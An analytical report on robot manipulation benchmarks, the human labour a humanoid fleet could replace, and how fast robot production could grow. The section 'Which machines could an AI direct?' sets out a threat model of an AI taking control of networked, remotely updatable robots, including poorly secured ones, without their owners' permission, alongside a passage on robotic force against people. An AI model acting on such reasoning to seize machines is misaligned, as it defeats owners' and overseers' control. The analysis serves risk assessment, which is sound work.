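The policy's 12.8% success rate also varied widely by task. Of its 23 successes, 11 were in two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. It never inserted the charger, hung a mug or put the cap on a pen. It often made partial progress, and with credit for that, its average score was 22.9 out of 100.

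Chen and colleagues also ran 42 tasks in simulation, where people succeeded less often. Expert teleoperators averaged 76%, while the best of 30 policies averaged 8.8%. The table gives the highest policy score for each type of task, so its last column includes scores from several policies.

| Type of simulated task | Expert teleoperators | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, half of them in altered scenes | 88% | 9% |
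| Precise movements | 64% | 12% |
| Many steps | 74% | 15% |
| Remembering earlier events | 74% | 12% |
| Instructions for new tasks | 80% | 2% |

People steering the robot had the most trouble with precise movements, failing in 36% of trials. The robot or the steering device may limit them there. Better hands wouldn't close the 78-point gap between people and policies on instructions for new tasks, which exists even though the training data includes the skills needed, such as grasping.

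### When the scene changes

Many policies depend heavily on the surroundings they trained in. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company X Square Robot, measured this in simulation. The company recorded training demonstrations in a virtual booth with green walls, where little changed between recordings. It then tested each policy on 38 tabletop tasks, both in scenes that resembled the booth and in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting and table surfaces. In the new scenes, many tasks also changed the objects, their layout or the wording of the instruction, and some changed the gripper, the camera positions or the height of the table.

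The company's own unreleased model had the best score among the trained policies, succeeding in 53.9% of trials in the familiar scenes and 34.3% in the unfamiliar ones. Its success rate fell only from 97.5% to 87.5% for putting fruit in a basket, but from 90% to zero for putting a cup on a plate. On the tasks that test physical skill, where only the appearance of the scene changed, average success fell from 40% to 32%.

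Chen and colleagues found an even larger drop in simulation. The policy with the best overall result scored 22 out of 100 in standard scenes but less than 2 when the researchers changed the lighting, background, objects and clutter. A factory can keep its lighting and layout constant, but a robot repairing other people's equipment would meet new surroundings on almost every job.

The simulated scores may be somewhat too low for precise work. X Square Robot built virtual copies of eight real tasks and tested a policy trained only on real robots on both the real and virtual versions. The real and simulated progress scores were strongly correlated (0.84 out of a maximum of 1). But the policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials and never in simulation, where the legs of the glasses tended to fold after a failed attempt.

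### Hands with fingers

Multi-fingered hands can in principle do much more than grippers, and Luo and colleagues tested them on 50 simulated tasks. Each hand had 20 joints that the policy could control separately. The best of eight policies trained on all the tasks succeeded in 29.1% of trials, with 100 trials per task. The average over the eight policies varied widely between skills:

| Skill | Average success |
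|---|---|
| Pushing or flicking without a grasp | 51% |
| Moving a door, drawer or lid | 43% |
| Grasping, carrying and releasing | 35% |
| Operating buttons, triggers and knobs | 14% |
| Pouring or filling | 13% |
| Turning an object in the hand | 11% |
| Using a held tool on another object | 3% |
| Fitting parts together precisely | 2% |

Many of the failures came after the robot had grasped the object. In one task, it had to move a computer mouse onto a pad and then click. In 443 of 800 trials, the fingers pressed a button too early, often by closing around the mouse. In another task, it had to turn two knobs to target positions and hold both there. Each hand reached its target in about half of the 800 trials, but both knobs were in position at the same time in only 38 trials, and only five trials succeeded. The hands kept turning the knobs past their targets.

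The policies were also slow. Luo and colleagues gave them three times as long as a fairly slow human demonstration took. The highest success rate within the length of the demonstration was 14.6%. On 16 further tasks with no training demonstrations, each of the eight policies succeeded less than 1% of the time.

*Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao et al., 2026) reports a similar result with a different simulated hand, the Shadow Hand. The best policy, again π0.5, succeeded in 24.4% of trials on 30 tasks, with 100 trials per task. It succeeded in 27.5% of trials on the 24 tasks for which it had 50 demonstrations each, and in 12.3% on the other six, for which it had only eight each, plus demonstrations of related tasks. No policy succeeded in more than about 5% of trials on assembly tasks such as inserting a plug.

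Kim and colleagues report much higher scores on physical robots. Their policy, trained on human video alone, succeeded in 81.7% of pick-and-place trials with five objects and in 63.9% of trials on three tasks they class as manipulation and tool use, with 24 trials per object or task. The robot opened a microwave door in 87.5% of trials and swept up debris with a brush in 62.5%, but pulled the trigger of a spray bottle correctly in only 41.7%. It succeeded in 80% of pick-and-place trials when the table held several objects, and in 76.7% with new objects of similar shapes.

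The high scores are partly due to simple tasks. In the main pick-and-place test, a single object stood in one of four positions on an empty table, and the container never moved. But the tasks weren't trivial, since two rival methods trained on the same demonstrations, also without robot data, averaged below 4%. Kim and colleagues credit the prediction of fingertip contact with a gain of 71 points over one of these rivals. This overstates the effect of contact prediction, because the rival also lacked the earlier training on a million clips and made its predictions in a different way.

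Their result is some evidence against Brooks's argument, in the previous section, that robots can't learn dexterity from video. The policy used no touch sensors, though people labeled the moments of contact in the videos. Grasping a teddy bear also requires much less dexterity than the fine work Brooks had in mind. Kim and colleagues say many of the remaining failures came from poor aim or too little force.

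### A general-purpose model in control

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, also controlled a robot in two of the simulated tests, without being trained on the tests' demonstrations. In X Square Robot's unfamiliar scenes, where the robots had grippers, it succeeded in 36.2% of trials. This was slightly more than the company's trained model, but with only 10 trials per test environment, the two are about level. GPT-6 Astra did better than the trained model on tasks that needed reasoning (47% against 36%) and worse on tasks that mainly tested physical skill (25% against 32%).

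GPT-6 was far too slow for most real work. It took more than 30 seconds to make each decision, during which the simulation was paused. The rules allowed up to 100 decisions per simulated minute, so a one-minute task could take more than 50 minutes of computing. Pausing the simulation also hides some failures, because a glass dropped in the real world would keep falling while the model computed its next move.

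With Luo and colleagues' 20-joint hands, GPT-6 succeeded in only 5.2% of trials on the 50 main tasks. It had to choose the position of each palm and up to 40 finger joints without a ready-made grasping movement. About 40% of its trials ended because it reached the limit on decisions, so a higher limit might have helped. The two tests also used different reasoning settings. Even so, the results suggest that a strong reasoning model can already operate a gripper in a new scene about as well as a specialised policy, if it has enough time. Faster models could therefore make existing grippers more useful.

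### What companies have demonstrated

Company demonstrations look much better than these test results, mainly because a company can choose a task and train for it at length. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini Robotics model on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each of six difficult tasks, and in 2025 reported an average success rate of 79%. The robot succeeded in every trial of packing a lunch box, which took more than two minutes.

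Figure has published some of the clearest data on speed. In June 2025 it reported that its humanoid took about four seconds to handle each parcel on a conveyor belt, or nearly 900 an hour, and turned about 95% of them so that a scanner could read the label. A 5% failure rate would mean about 45 wrongly placed parcels an hour. A warehouse might accept that if missed parcels can go round again, but the same failure rate would be far too high for handling glassware.

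Physical Intelligence has shown longer runs. After practice, its robots made espresso drinks for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for a factory. Without this kind of practice, they averaged 52% on Holson's household tasks, which is a better guide than these runs to how they did on jobs that someone else had chosen.

Generalist, another American company, has focused on collecting data. It said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, about 15,000 times the 18 hours that Chen and colleagues supplied for their physical tasks. Policies trained on that much data may be well ahead of the public models in the 2026 tests. The company figures above are also from 2025, so they probably understate what the best private systems can do now. They can't show by how much, because the companies used different tasks and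 set their own rules.

### Robot hands and human hands

Some robot hands now have nearly as many joints as a human hand, which can move in more than 20 independent ways. The simulated hands in these tests had 16, 20 or 22 controllable joints. Kim and colleagues used physical hands with only six independently driven movements each, and a standard gripper only opens and closes.

Extra joints haven't yet brought much benefit on simple tasks. In *DexSuite*, Houssaini, He and colleagues (2026) trained the same kinds of policy to use a gripper and a 16-joint hand on five simulated tasks. All six versions pushed better with the hand, but four lifted better with the gripper. On two harder tasks, spraying paint and toasting bread, the shape of the objects ruled out a simple gripper, but policies with a 22-joint hand succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

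The difference in touch is much larger. Cheng and colleagues' simulated hands had 123 touch sensors each, while a human hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors. Flat sensor pads can be denser. Houssaini and colleagues simulated an existing type with 384 sensing points 2 mm apart, but a single human fingertip has roughly 1,000 receptors. Using touch data also doesn't necessarily make a robot more successful. KineDex, a policy designed to use touch, succeeded in 22% of trials on Cheng and colleagues' 24 better-documented tasks, a lower rate than π0.5, which relies mainly on vision.

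Lack of force limits slender robot hands more than it limits robots in general. An adult can typically pinch with 50 to 80 newtons between thumb and index finger, while many motor-driven robot fingers can exert roughly 10 to 30. Industrial grippers can be far stronger than any person, but they lack most of a hand's flexibility. Designers of robot hands have to fit motors, gears or cables for each joint into a small space, and stronger parts are usually larger and heavier.

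Durability may matter more than force for a working fleet. A hand that closes once every five seconds for 20 hours a day makes about 5 million grasps a year. Human skin and tendons repair minor damage themselves, whereas someone has to replace a worn cable or a torn rubber fingertip. Chen and colleagues' 180 physical trials took less than three and a half hours, far too short to reveal wear. There is little public evidence from long use. Some of it comes from Figure, which reported that the forearm was the part that failed most often at the BMW plant but didn't give a failure rate.

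### Reliability over many steps

Under the same assumptions as for the 100-step job in the first section, a robot that completes each of *n* steps with probability *p* finishes the job with probability *P* = *pⁿ*. The last column of the table gives the average working time between failures if each step takes 10 seconds.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Average time between failures |
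|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 17 minutes |
| 99.9% | 90% | 2.8 hours |
| 99.99% | 99% | 28 hours |

One person could look after many robots that each need help once a day, but very few that need it every 17 minutes.

We can also use the same formula to estimate success per step from a test result. X Square Robot also tested its model on three simulated tasks with a wheeled robot, each with five stages: drive to the object, pick it up, carry it, put it down and withdraw the arm. The robot finished 58% of trials in familiar scenes and 5% in unfamiliar ones. If all stages were equally hard, it would have succeeded at each stage about 90% of the time in familiar scenes and 55% in unfamiliar ones (the fifth roots of 0.58 and 0.05), both far below 99%.

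Some steps in a task can be harder than others. In another of the company's simulated experiments, the robot had to build a tower of 12 blocks. With the best training data, it completed the fifth layer in 45% of trials and the sixth in 30%, and it never finished the tower in 20 attempts. Each new layer needed more precise placement than the last, so the robot became more likely to fail as the tower got taller.

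Robots can complete long tasks much more often if they recover from their mistakes. A robot that fails at 1% of steps has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a failure. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten failures, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting failure, and its chance of success rises to 90%. Current policies are poor at recovering. Chen and colleagues saw many of them fail to line up a key and still try to insert it. In Luo and colleagues' tests, 65% to 83% of the trials that ran out of time, depending on the policy, made no further measurable progress once they had lasted as long as a human demonstration, though the hands kept moving.

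### Is there a measured trend?

No sound measurement yet shows how fast robot dexterity is improving. The closest is Chen and colleagues' physical test, in which Physical Intelligence's 2024 model, π0, succeeded in 1.7% of trials and its 2025 successor, π0.5, in 12.8%. That is a large improvement on identical tasks, but two models from one company don't establish a trend, and several policies from 2026 did worse than π0.5 on the same test.

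Comparing scores from different tests doesn't help. The table shows the results for π0.5, which the researchers trained separately for each test.

| Test | Setting | π0.5 | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | physical, grippers | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | simulated, grippers | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| *X2Real Technical Report* | simulated, grippers, familiar scenes | 26.1% | 53.9% |
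| *X2Real Technical Report* | simulated, grippers, unfamiliar scenes | 16.1% | 34.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | simulated, 20-joint hands | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues | simulated, Shadow Hands | 24.4% | 24.4% |

The same base model scores from 7% to 26%. A chart of the best result from a different test each year could therefore show rapid progress or decline just because the tasks had changed.

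A better measure would repeat the same physical tasks every year and include the strongest private models. Chen and colleagues' test could be part of such a measure. When they ran it three times with each of three policies, overall success rates varied between runs by only about one percentage point, so the test could detect a fairly small improvement. But a developer must release its model to get a verified place on the public ranking, and the companies with the best robots may not want to release theirs.

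## How much human work could a robot fleet of a given size replace?

A fleet's labour equivalent is the number of full-time human workers whose output it could match. It can be well above or well below the number of robots, because a robot can work through the night but may also be slow, drop things and need a technician. A rough estimate is

*L* = *N* × (*h*ᵣ / *h*ₕ) × *v* × *s* × *q* − *M*

Here *N* is the number of robots in working use, *h*ᵣ and *h*ₕ are the hours a robot and a person work each week, and *v* is the robot's speed relative to a person's. The share of tasks it can do is *s*, the share of attempts that succeed is *q*, and *M* is the number of full-time people who supervise and repair the fleet. The formula is only accounting, and it's easy to count something twice. For example, a manufacturer's claim that its robot is half as productive as a person probably already accounts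 for failed attempts.

### What forecasters assume

Forecasts of a robot economy tend to assume robots with no weaknesses. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) assumes humanoids that can do every physical task, with AI controlling them as well as the most productive workers would. Each robot works three times as many hours as a person and does twice as much per hour, so it replaces six average workers. At $40,000 per worker, that is $240,000 of work a year.

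Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of one worker who costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks. Saving $30,000 at that wage takes 1,000 hours, and six weeks contain 1,008 hours, so the robot fills one post day and night. Covering that post would take 4.2 people working 40 hours a week each.

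The two estimates differ in both the hours robots work and their speed. If Forethought's robot also worked all 168 hours of the week, it would replace 8.4 people. Neither estimate subtracts human supervisors, because both describe economies in which machines also do the supervising.

### Hours and speed at work

Many working humanoids run for about as many hours a day as a person works. At a factory in South Carolina, Agility's Digit moves 25-pound baskets of bearing parts in two four-hour shifts a day, with a break to recharge, according to IIoT World. Agility's Digits have together worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). That is about as many hours as 33 full-time employees work in a year.

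McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* identifies the battery as the main obstacle to longer hours. Humanoid.guide's *Walker S2*, an unverified listing, says UBTECH's Walker S2 runs for about two hours per charge, though the company's videos show the robot replacing its own battery. Wheeled robots can work longer hours. IIoT World reports that AgiBot's G2 runs day and night with less than 4% downtime, which would be at least 161 hours a week.

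Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* implies that the robot loaded about 72 metal parts an hour over the whole deployment. The production line required three every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour, so the robot averaged 56% of the required pace, though stoppages elsewhere on the line may explain part of the shortfall. Figure says the robot worked ten-hour shifts, five days a week, so it did the work of about 0.7 people working 40-hour weeks. In early 2025 Figure's chief executive spoke of a "fleet" at the plant, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that a single robot was doing one limited chore.

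Figure's newer model has done much better at sorting parcels. In a ten-hour contest, the robot averaged 2.83 seconds per parcel and a human intern 2.79, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. In a longer run that began in May 2026, three robots sorted about 249,560 parcels in 200 hours without teleoperation, according to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026). Their combined rate was one parcel every 2.9 seconds, about the output of a single robot. The robots handed over to one another, so the three apparently covered one round-the-clock post, each working about 56 hours a week.

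*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) judged an earlier Figure robot, which took about four seconds per parcel, to be four times slower than an average worker. That would put the worker at about one second per parcel, which seems too fast to sustain for a whole shift, so the intern may be the fairer comparison.

They also describe a robot from the company DYNA that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours at about 60% of human speed. It succeeded 99.4% of the time and needed no help.

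| Robot | Hours relative to a 40-hour week | Output per hour relative to a person | Workers replaced per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's ideal robot | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Binder's example | 4.2 | 1 | 4.2 |
| DYNA, folding napkins | 4.2, if it kept going all week | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Figure 03, sorting parcels | 1.4 | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| Figure 02, loading parts at BMW | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.7 |

The last three rows come from single tasks that suited the robots and don't subtract any human staff. Other results vary widely. UBTECH's chief brand officer said in January that the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). The company aims for 80% by 2027. A sewing-factory robot from the Chinese company Aitu is 20% to 30% as efficient as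 a person, and a reporter watched it take ten seconds just to bring a piece of fabric to the table, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).

At the other extreme, a G2 robot cut the time for tapping holes in seat-belt parts from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), so at its best it did about 40% more per hour than a person. In another trial, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, so its true failure rate for that task under those conditions is probably below about 0.13%.

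### Supervision and repair

Agility spends about $15,000 a year on software and maintenance for each Digit robot, according to *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the company's merger filing. That is a tenth of the $150,000 the robot costs to build. *How quickly could robots scale up?* (Todd) assumes these costs are a third of the purchase price per year, or about $3,300 for a $10,000 robot.

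It's also unclear how long the robots last. Agility assumes five years. Todd assumes three years of continuous work, or about 26,000 hours, which is roughly 20 times the hours Figure reported from BMW. Agility wrote off $2.8 million in assets in 2025. Sankar interprets this as older robots leaving service early, but the filing doesn't specify which assets.

Data on supervision are even scarcer. Figure aimed for no human interventions per shift at BMW but hasn't published how many there were. Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI* describes a two-week trial at a German electronics factory in which a humanoid moved 60 containers an hour and succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. The robot was available for over eight hours but ran autonomously for "more than 30 minutes" at a stretch.

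At that pace, a 90% success rate would mean about six failures an hour. If a person needs one minute to deal with each, a robot that works 50 hours a week needs five hours of human help, or 0.125 of a full-time worker. If half of Agility's $15,000 pays for technicians who cost $100,000 a year each, that adds another 0.075. The total is 0.2 workers per robot, or one person for every five robots.

Some of the human work that robots need is harder to include in the formula. People have to change the Walker S2's hands for different tasks. Yangcheng Evening News reports that humanoids training at a Zeekr car factory went back to the laboratory for adjustment before returning to the factory floor. Robots away for adjustment count toward the stock but do no work.

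### A million humanoids

The share of tasks a robot can do is the hardest factor to measure. Rivière and Denain rated robots of any shape on 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks. They found proven commercial use for only two, picking varied items in warehouses and underwater inspection. Two more were in pilot use, and the other ten hadn't got past the laboratory. Two out of 14, or about 0.14, is a crude estimate of the share, since the tasks aren't a representative sample of human work and neither of the two successes came from a humanoid.

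The table applies the formula to a million full-size humanoids. The column for today uses Figure's hours at BMW, the middle of UBTECH's productivity range and the Siemens success rate. It assumes that the robots are spread across ordinary jobs and stand idle when they meet a task they can't do, so they need only 14% of the human support estimated above. The other column uses Forethought's ideal robot.

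| Factor | Today | Ideal | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours relative to a person | 1.25 | 3 | 2.4 times |
| Speed relative to a person | 0.4 | 2 | 5 times |
| Share of tasks | 0.14 | 1 | 7 times |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| Workers replaced, before subtracting staff | 64,000 | 6 million | 93 times |
| Supervisors and repairers | 29,000 | 0 | |
| Labour equivalent | about 35,000 | 6 million | about 170 times |

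The share of tasks the robots can do matters most, followed by speed. But employers can choose where to put their robots. If they gave all million robots jobs made up entirely of tasks the robots could do, the share would be 1 and speed would become the most important factor. The robots would then replace 450,000 workers and need 200,000 people to look after them, leaving a labour equivalent of 250,000. A million such jobs may well exist in a world labour force of 3.8 billion, but a fleet of hundreds of millions would soon run out of them, so versatility matters more as the fleet grows.

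Reliability also matters more than the table suggests, because people have to fix the failures. If each failure took five minutes to fix instead of one, the million robots in well-chosen jobs would need about 700,000 staff to do the work of 450,000 people. With five-minute fixes but a 99% success rate, they would need about 140,000 staff.

Factories had built fewer than 60,000 humanoids by the end of September 2026. Even if all of them were full-size, in working order and in suitable jobs, at today's values they would do the work of only about 15,000 people. The real figure is probably much lower, since most of these robots are used for performances, teaching or data collection.

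### Labour and force

A robot fleet's labour equivalent doesn't measure how much physical force the fleet could use against people. An FPV drone can't do any factory work, so its labour equivalent there is zero, yet it can kill someone several kilometres away. An industrial arm may replace several welders, but it can only injure people within its reach and can't guard a road or pursue anyone.

Force depends on how far a machine can travel, what it can carry, how long it can stay somewhere and how easily an opponent can stop it, and the formula includes none of these.

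Labour can become force if workers use it to make weapons. Binder argues that a fully automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, without human workers in its arms factories. But making weapons takes time, and the robots must be able to do the particular work that arms factories need. A million robots that can only stack boxes can't make explosives. Force also depends on labour, because an army with many FPV drones but no workers to make more would soon run out.

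### Which machines could an AI direct?

The fleet an AI could direct includes only robots that have a network connection, accept remote updates and don't depend on a human operator. Some humanoids meet all three conditions. Agility manages fleets across several sites through a cloud platform, according to The Robot Report, and Sacra's *Agility's RaaS Turns Robots Into Labor* says the company can send new skills to robots it owns and rents out. Figure's parcel sorters ran their policy on board. A robot like that could keep working without a network connection, so disconnecting it might come too late if an AI had already replaced its software. Some commercial robots are also poorly secured, which could let an AI take control of them without the owner's permission.

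Most industrial robots and attack drones are less open to AI control because they follow fixed scripts or have human operators. There seems to be no published figure for the share of robots that meet all three conditions. Multiplying the separate shares would be misleading, because a robot that can be updated remotely almost certainly has a network connection too.

If the three shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, the share that meets all the conditions is at least *a* + *b* + *c* − 2 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smallest of the three. If 90% of a fleet has a connection, 80% accepts remote updates and 60% can work without an operator, an AI could direct between 30% and 60% of it. For the million humanoids in well-chosen jobs, that would mean a labour equivalent of 75,000 to 150,000 workers, if the robots it could direct were typical of the fleet.

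The amount of human work a fleet can replace could rise quickly without any new robots. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, as people have done with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. A teleoperated machine already has a channel for its operator's commands, so an AI with enough skill might take the operator's place.

The people on site would be harder to replace. In the example, a million humanoids in suitable jobs need 200,000 people to free them when they get stuck and to repair them. If those people walked out, many of the robots might be stuck within minutes, at six failures an hour, unless they could recover by themselves or help one another. The labour equivalent therefore wouldn't rise to 450,000, even though there would be no staff left to subtract.

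## How fast could robot production grow with humans running the factories?

Companies had shipped fewer than 60,000 humanoids by the end of September 2026. Even if each did the work of six people, as Forethought's ideal robot would, they would replace only about one worker in 10,000 worldwide. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, their effect would depend on how fast factories could make more of them.

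The April 2026 study by Denain and Rivière is the most detailed attempt to estimate how fast robot production could grow with humans running the factories. They look first at how fast production is growing now and how fast it grew in past emergencies, then at which factories and parts would run short. They mostly leave out robots that help build other robots, because these would matter only once many capable robots were already at work.

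### The trend so far

In Denain and Rivière's trend for humanoids, about 16,000 were made in 2025 and annual production doubles every 6 months. Production of quadrupeds doubles every 10 months, and production of robotic arms doubles about every 8 years.

They trust the humanoid trend least, because the numbers are still small and few buyers need the robots for productive work. But humanoid numbers have grown faster than those of many products at a similar stage. Makers have also barely begun to invest in automated production lines, so growth might stay high for longer.

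If all the trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots in 2031. These seem to be totals built up over several years, since a doubling time of 33 months would mean only about 73 million drones were made in 2031. Reaching 75 million humanoids would take about 12 doublings.

### Did the humanoid trend hold in 2026?

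Production that doubles every six months quadruples in a year, so the trend implies about 64,000 humanoids in 2026. Production should double from the first half of the year to the second, which gives about 21,300 for January to June, 17,700 for the third quarter and 25,000 for the fourth.

Counterpoint Research's figures are the fairest test, because its count for 2025 was also 16,000. It counted just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, slightly ahead of the trend. Third-quarter shipments were about 10% below the trend, at just over 16,000 according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). To reach 64,000 for the year, companies would have to ship about 26,000 in the fourth quarter, 60% more than in the third.

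If shipments grew at a steady rate through the year, Counterpoint's figures imply growth of about 29% per quarter, which would double shipments every eight months. The total for 2026 would then be about 59,000, rather than the 54,000 expected if the fourth quarter only matches the third.

Other counts for the first half also fit the trend fairly well. IDC's figure of about 18,000 for 2025 implies 24,000 for the half, and IDC counted nearly 25,000. Smart Analytics Global's count of 19,100 is about 10% below the 21,300 expected from Denain and Rivière's baseline. Only the Chinese industry committee's doubtful 40,000 is far from the trend. The 2025 baseline is also uncertain. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, estimates that China made 12,800 humanoids that year, about 90% of the world total. That implies 14,200 worldwide, and only 57,000 in 2026 if the trend holds.

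Shipment figures also leave out robots that companies build for their own use, which may matter in 2026. Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in August, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which cites The Information. Tesla kept most of them for testing, training and data collection. Counterpoint attributes only 15% of third-quarter shipments, or about 2,400 robots, to all companies outside its top five, so it probably leaves out most of Tesla's. If Tesla builds 500 a week from August to December, it will add about 11,000, and world production for 2026 will be 65,000 to 70,000.

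Humanoid production has therefore stayed close to the trend for another year. But there is still reason to distrust the trend, because most of these robots don't do productive work either.

### What wars did to production

A leap in robot abilities would cause a sudden large rise in demand, called a demand shock. Denain and Rivière looked at war industries to estimate how production might respond. For each industry, they compared the annual multiplier before and after the shock. The annual multiplier is one year's production divided by the previous year's. The last column is the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it.

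| Case | Before the shock | After the shock | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |

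Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock can accelerate production by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. An acceleration of 1.4 took Soviet tank production from growing 32% a year (1.32x) to growing 91% a year (1.91x).

The range excludes synthetic rubber at the top and FPV drones at the bottom. Excluding rubber is easy to justify because the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build even with huge government funding. The case for excluding drones is weaker, since they are the only robots in the table.

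However, the drone figures look wrong. Ukraine's production alone rose from a few hundred drones in 2022 to about 2 million in 2024, which is far more than 32% a year. The 32% figure is close to the 29% growth rate for drones of all kinds, so it may include millions of camera drones that have little to do with the war. Growth in FPV drone production alone probably accelerated much more.

Quadruped production, for example, is currently growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Multiplying that by 1.4, the low end of the range, gives 3.2, a doubling time of about seven months. Multiplying it by 2.2, the high end, gives 5.1, a doubling time of about five months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, Denain and Rivière expect doubling times of 10 to 16 months after a shock.

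For humanoids, they suppose that growth slows to one doubling every nine months, a multiplier of about 2.5, and that production reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, when the shock hits. With an acceleration *a*, annual production three years later is

*P* = 200,000 × (2.52 × *a*)³

| Acceleration | Humanoids per year at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no shock) | 3.2 million |
| 1.19 (the drone case) | 5.4 million |
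| 1.4 | 8.8 million |
| 2.2 | 34 million |

Denain and Rivière round the last two results to a range of 10 to 30 million. Because the formula cubes the acceleration, a modest disagreement about which war is the best comparison changes the answer severalfold.

Robot production could also grow faster or slower than wartime production did. The market for a robot that could replace most manual workers might be much larger than any market for tanks, so companies would have more money to spend on removing bottlenecks. But a wartime government can order car makers to stop making cars, while a robot company would have to outbid them for workers, buildings and parts.

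### Building the factories

The time needed to build new factories would delay any large increase in humanoid production. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. Outside China, similar projects typically take two years or more.

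In the West, converting an existing car plant is faster, taking about 6 to 10 months. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles.

Tesla is now testing this approach with Optimus. It stopped making the Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and began converting the line. By late October it had installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). That timing fits the 6 to 10 months well.

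A new production line can't necessarily run at full speed. A million robots a year is about 20,000 a week, and in August Tesla was making a few percent of that. Elon Musk said the full rate was at least a year away because parts of the design were still changing. The Information also reported misaligned parts on the line and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes. Denain and Rivière's construction times therefore better indicate the earliest a factory could make its first robots than when it would reach full production.

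One estimate of the floor space needed to make humanoids is based on RoboFab, Agility's factory in Oregon, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. If it reaches 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to a car factory's 0.1 cars. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 very large Tesla factories.

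RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so nobody has yet shown that it can reach this density. The staffing estimate is even less certain. Denain and Rivière expect 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers for 10 million robots a year, or one for every 80 to 250 robots. RoboFab plans 500 staff, and scaling that up by floor space gives nearly 800,000 workers. A shortage of workers is unlikely to hold back production for long, because even the higher number is small compared with the world's labour force and most of the jobs don't need advanced skills.

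### Gearboxes and other parts

The parts most likely to run short are reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière assume a fairly simple humanoid with 6 planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs and 4 cycloidal reducers for joints such as the elbows. Their totals also imply about 12 strain wave gears, a compact type for wrists and other tight spaces. Dividing world production by the number per robot gives the most humanoids that the current supply could support:

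- planetary: 3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year
- cycloidal: 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000
- strain wave: 12 million ÷ 12 = 1 million

The true limit is lower because other machines need these gearboxes too. If each of the roughly 600,000 industrial robots installed in a year uses six, those robots already take 3.6 million of the 17 million.

The limit of 500,000 was about 30 times humanoid production in 2025, but shipments reached an annual rate of 64,000 in the third quarter of 2026. If shipments doubled every eight months, they would reach 500,000 a year in the second half of 2028.

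Dexterous hands would tighten the limit considerably. According to Denain and Rivière, the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) in each hand, and widespread use of such hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Tripling it would add 44 reducers to the 22 in their simple design. If all 44 were strain wave gears, a supply of 12 million strain wave gears would be enough for only about 214,000 robots. Existing factories might also struggle to make gears small enough for fingers. Lambert reported that in October an Optimus engineer named the hand and the robot's custom gears among the hardest remaining hardware problems.

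Many early jobs don't need such hands, however. A robot that moves boxes in a warehouse can use a simple gripper.

Makers could also expand the supply of reducers fairly quickly. Making reducers requires precision measured in micrometres, but not the clean rooms that computer chips need, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily and accepting low profits. Denain and Rivière think supply will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and they consider growth of 10 to 30 times plausible with one.

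Several other parts would also run short at higher volumes. The table shows how far their supply would have to grow, assuming it all went to humanoids.

| Part | Humanoids per year from current supply | Growth needed for 3 million | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
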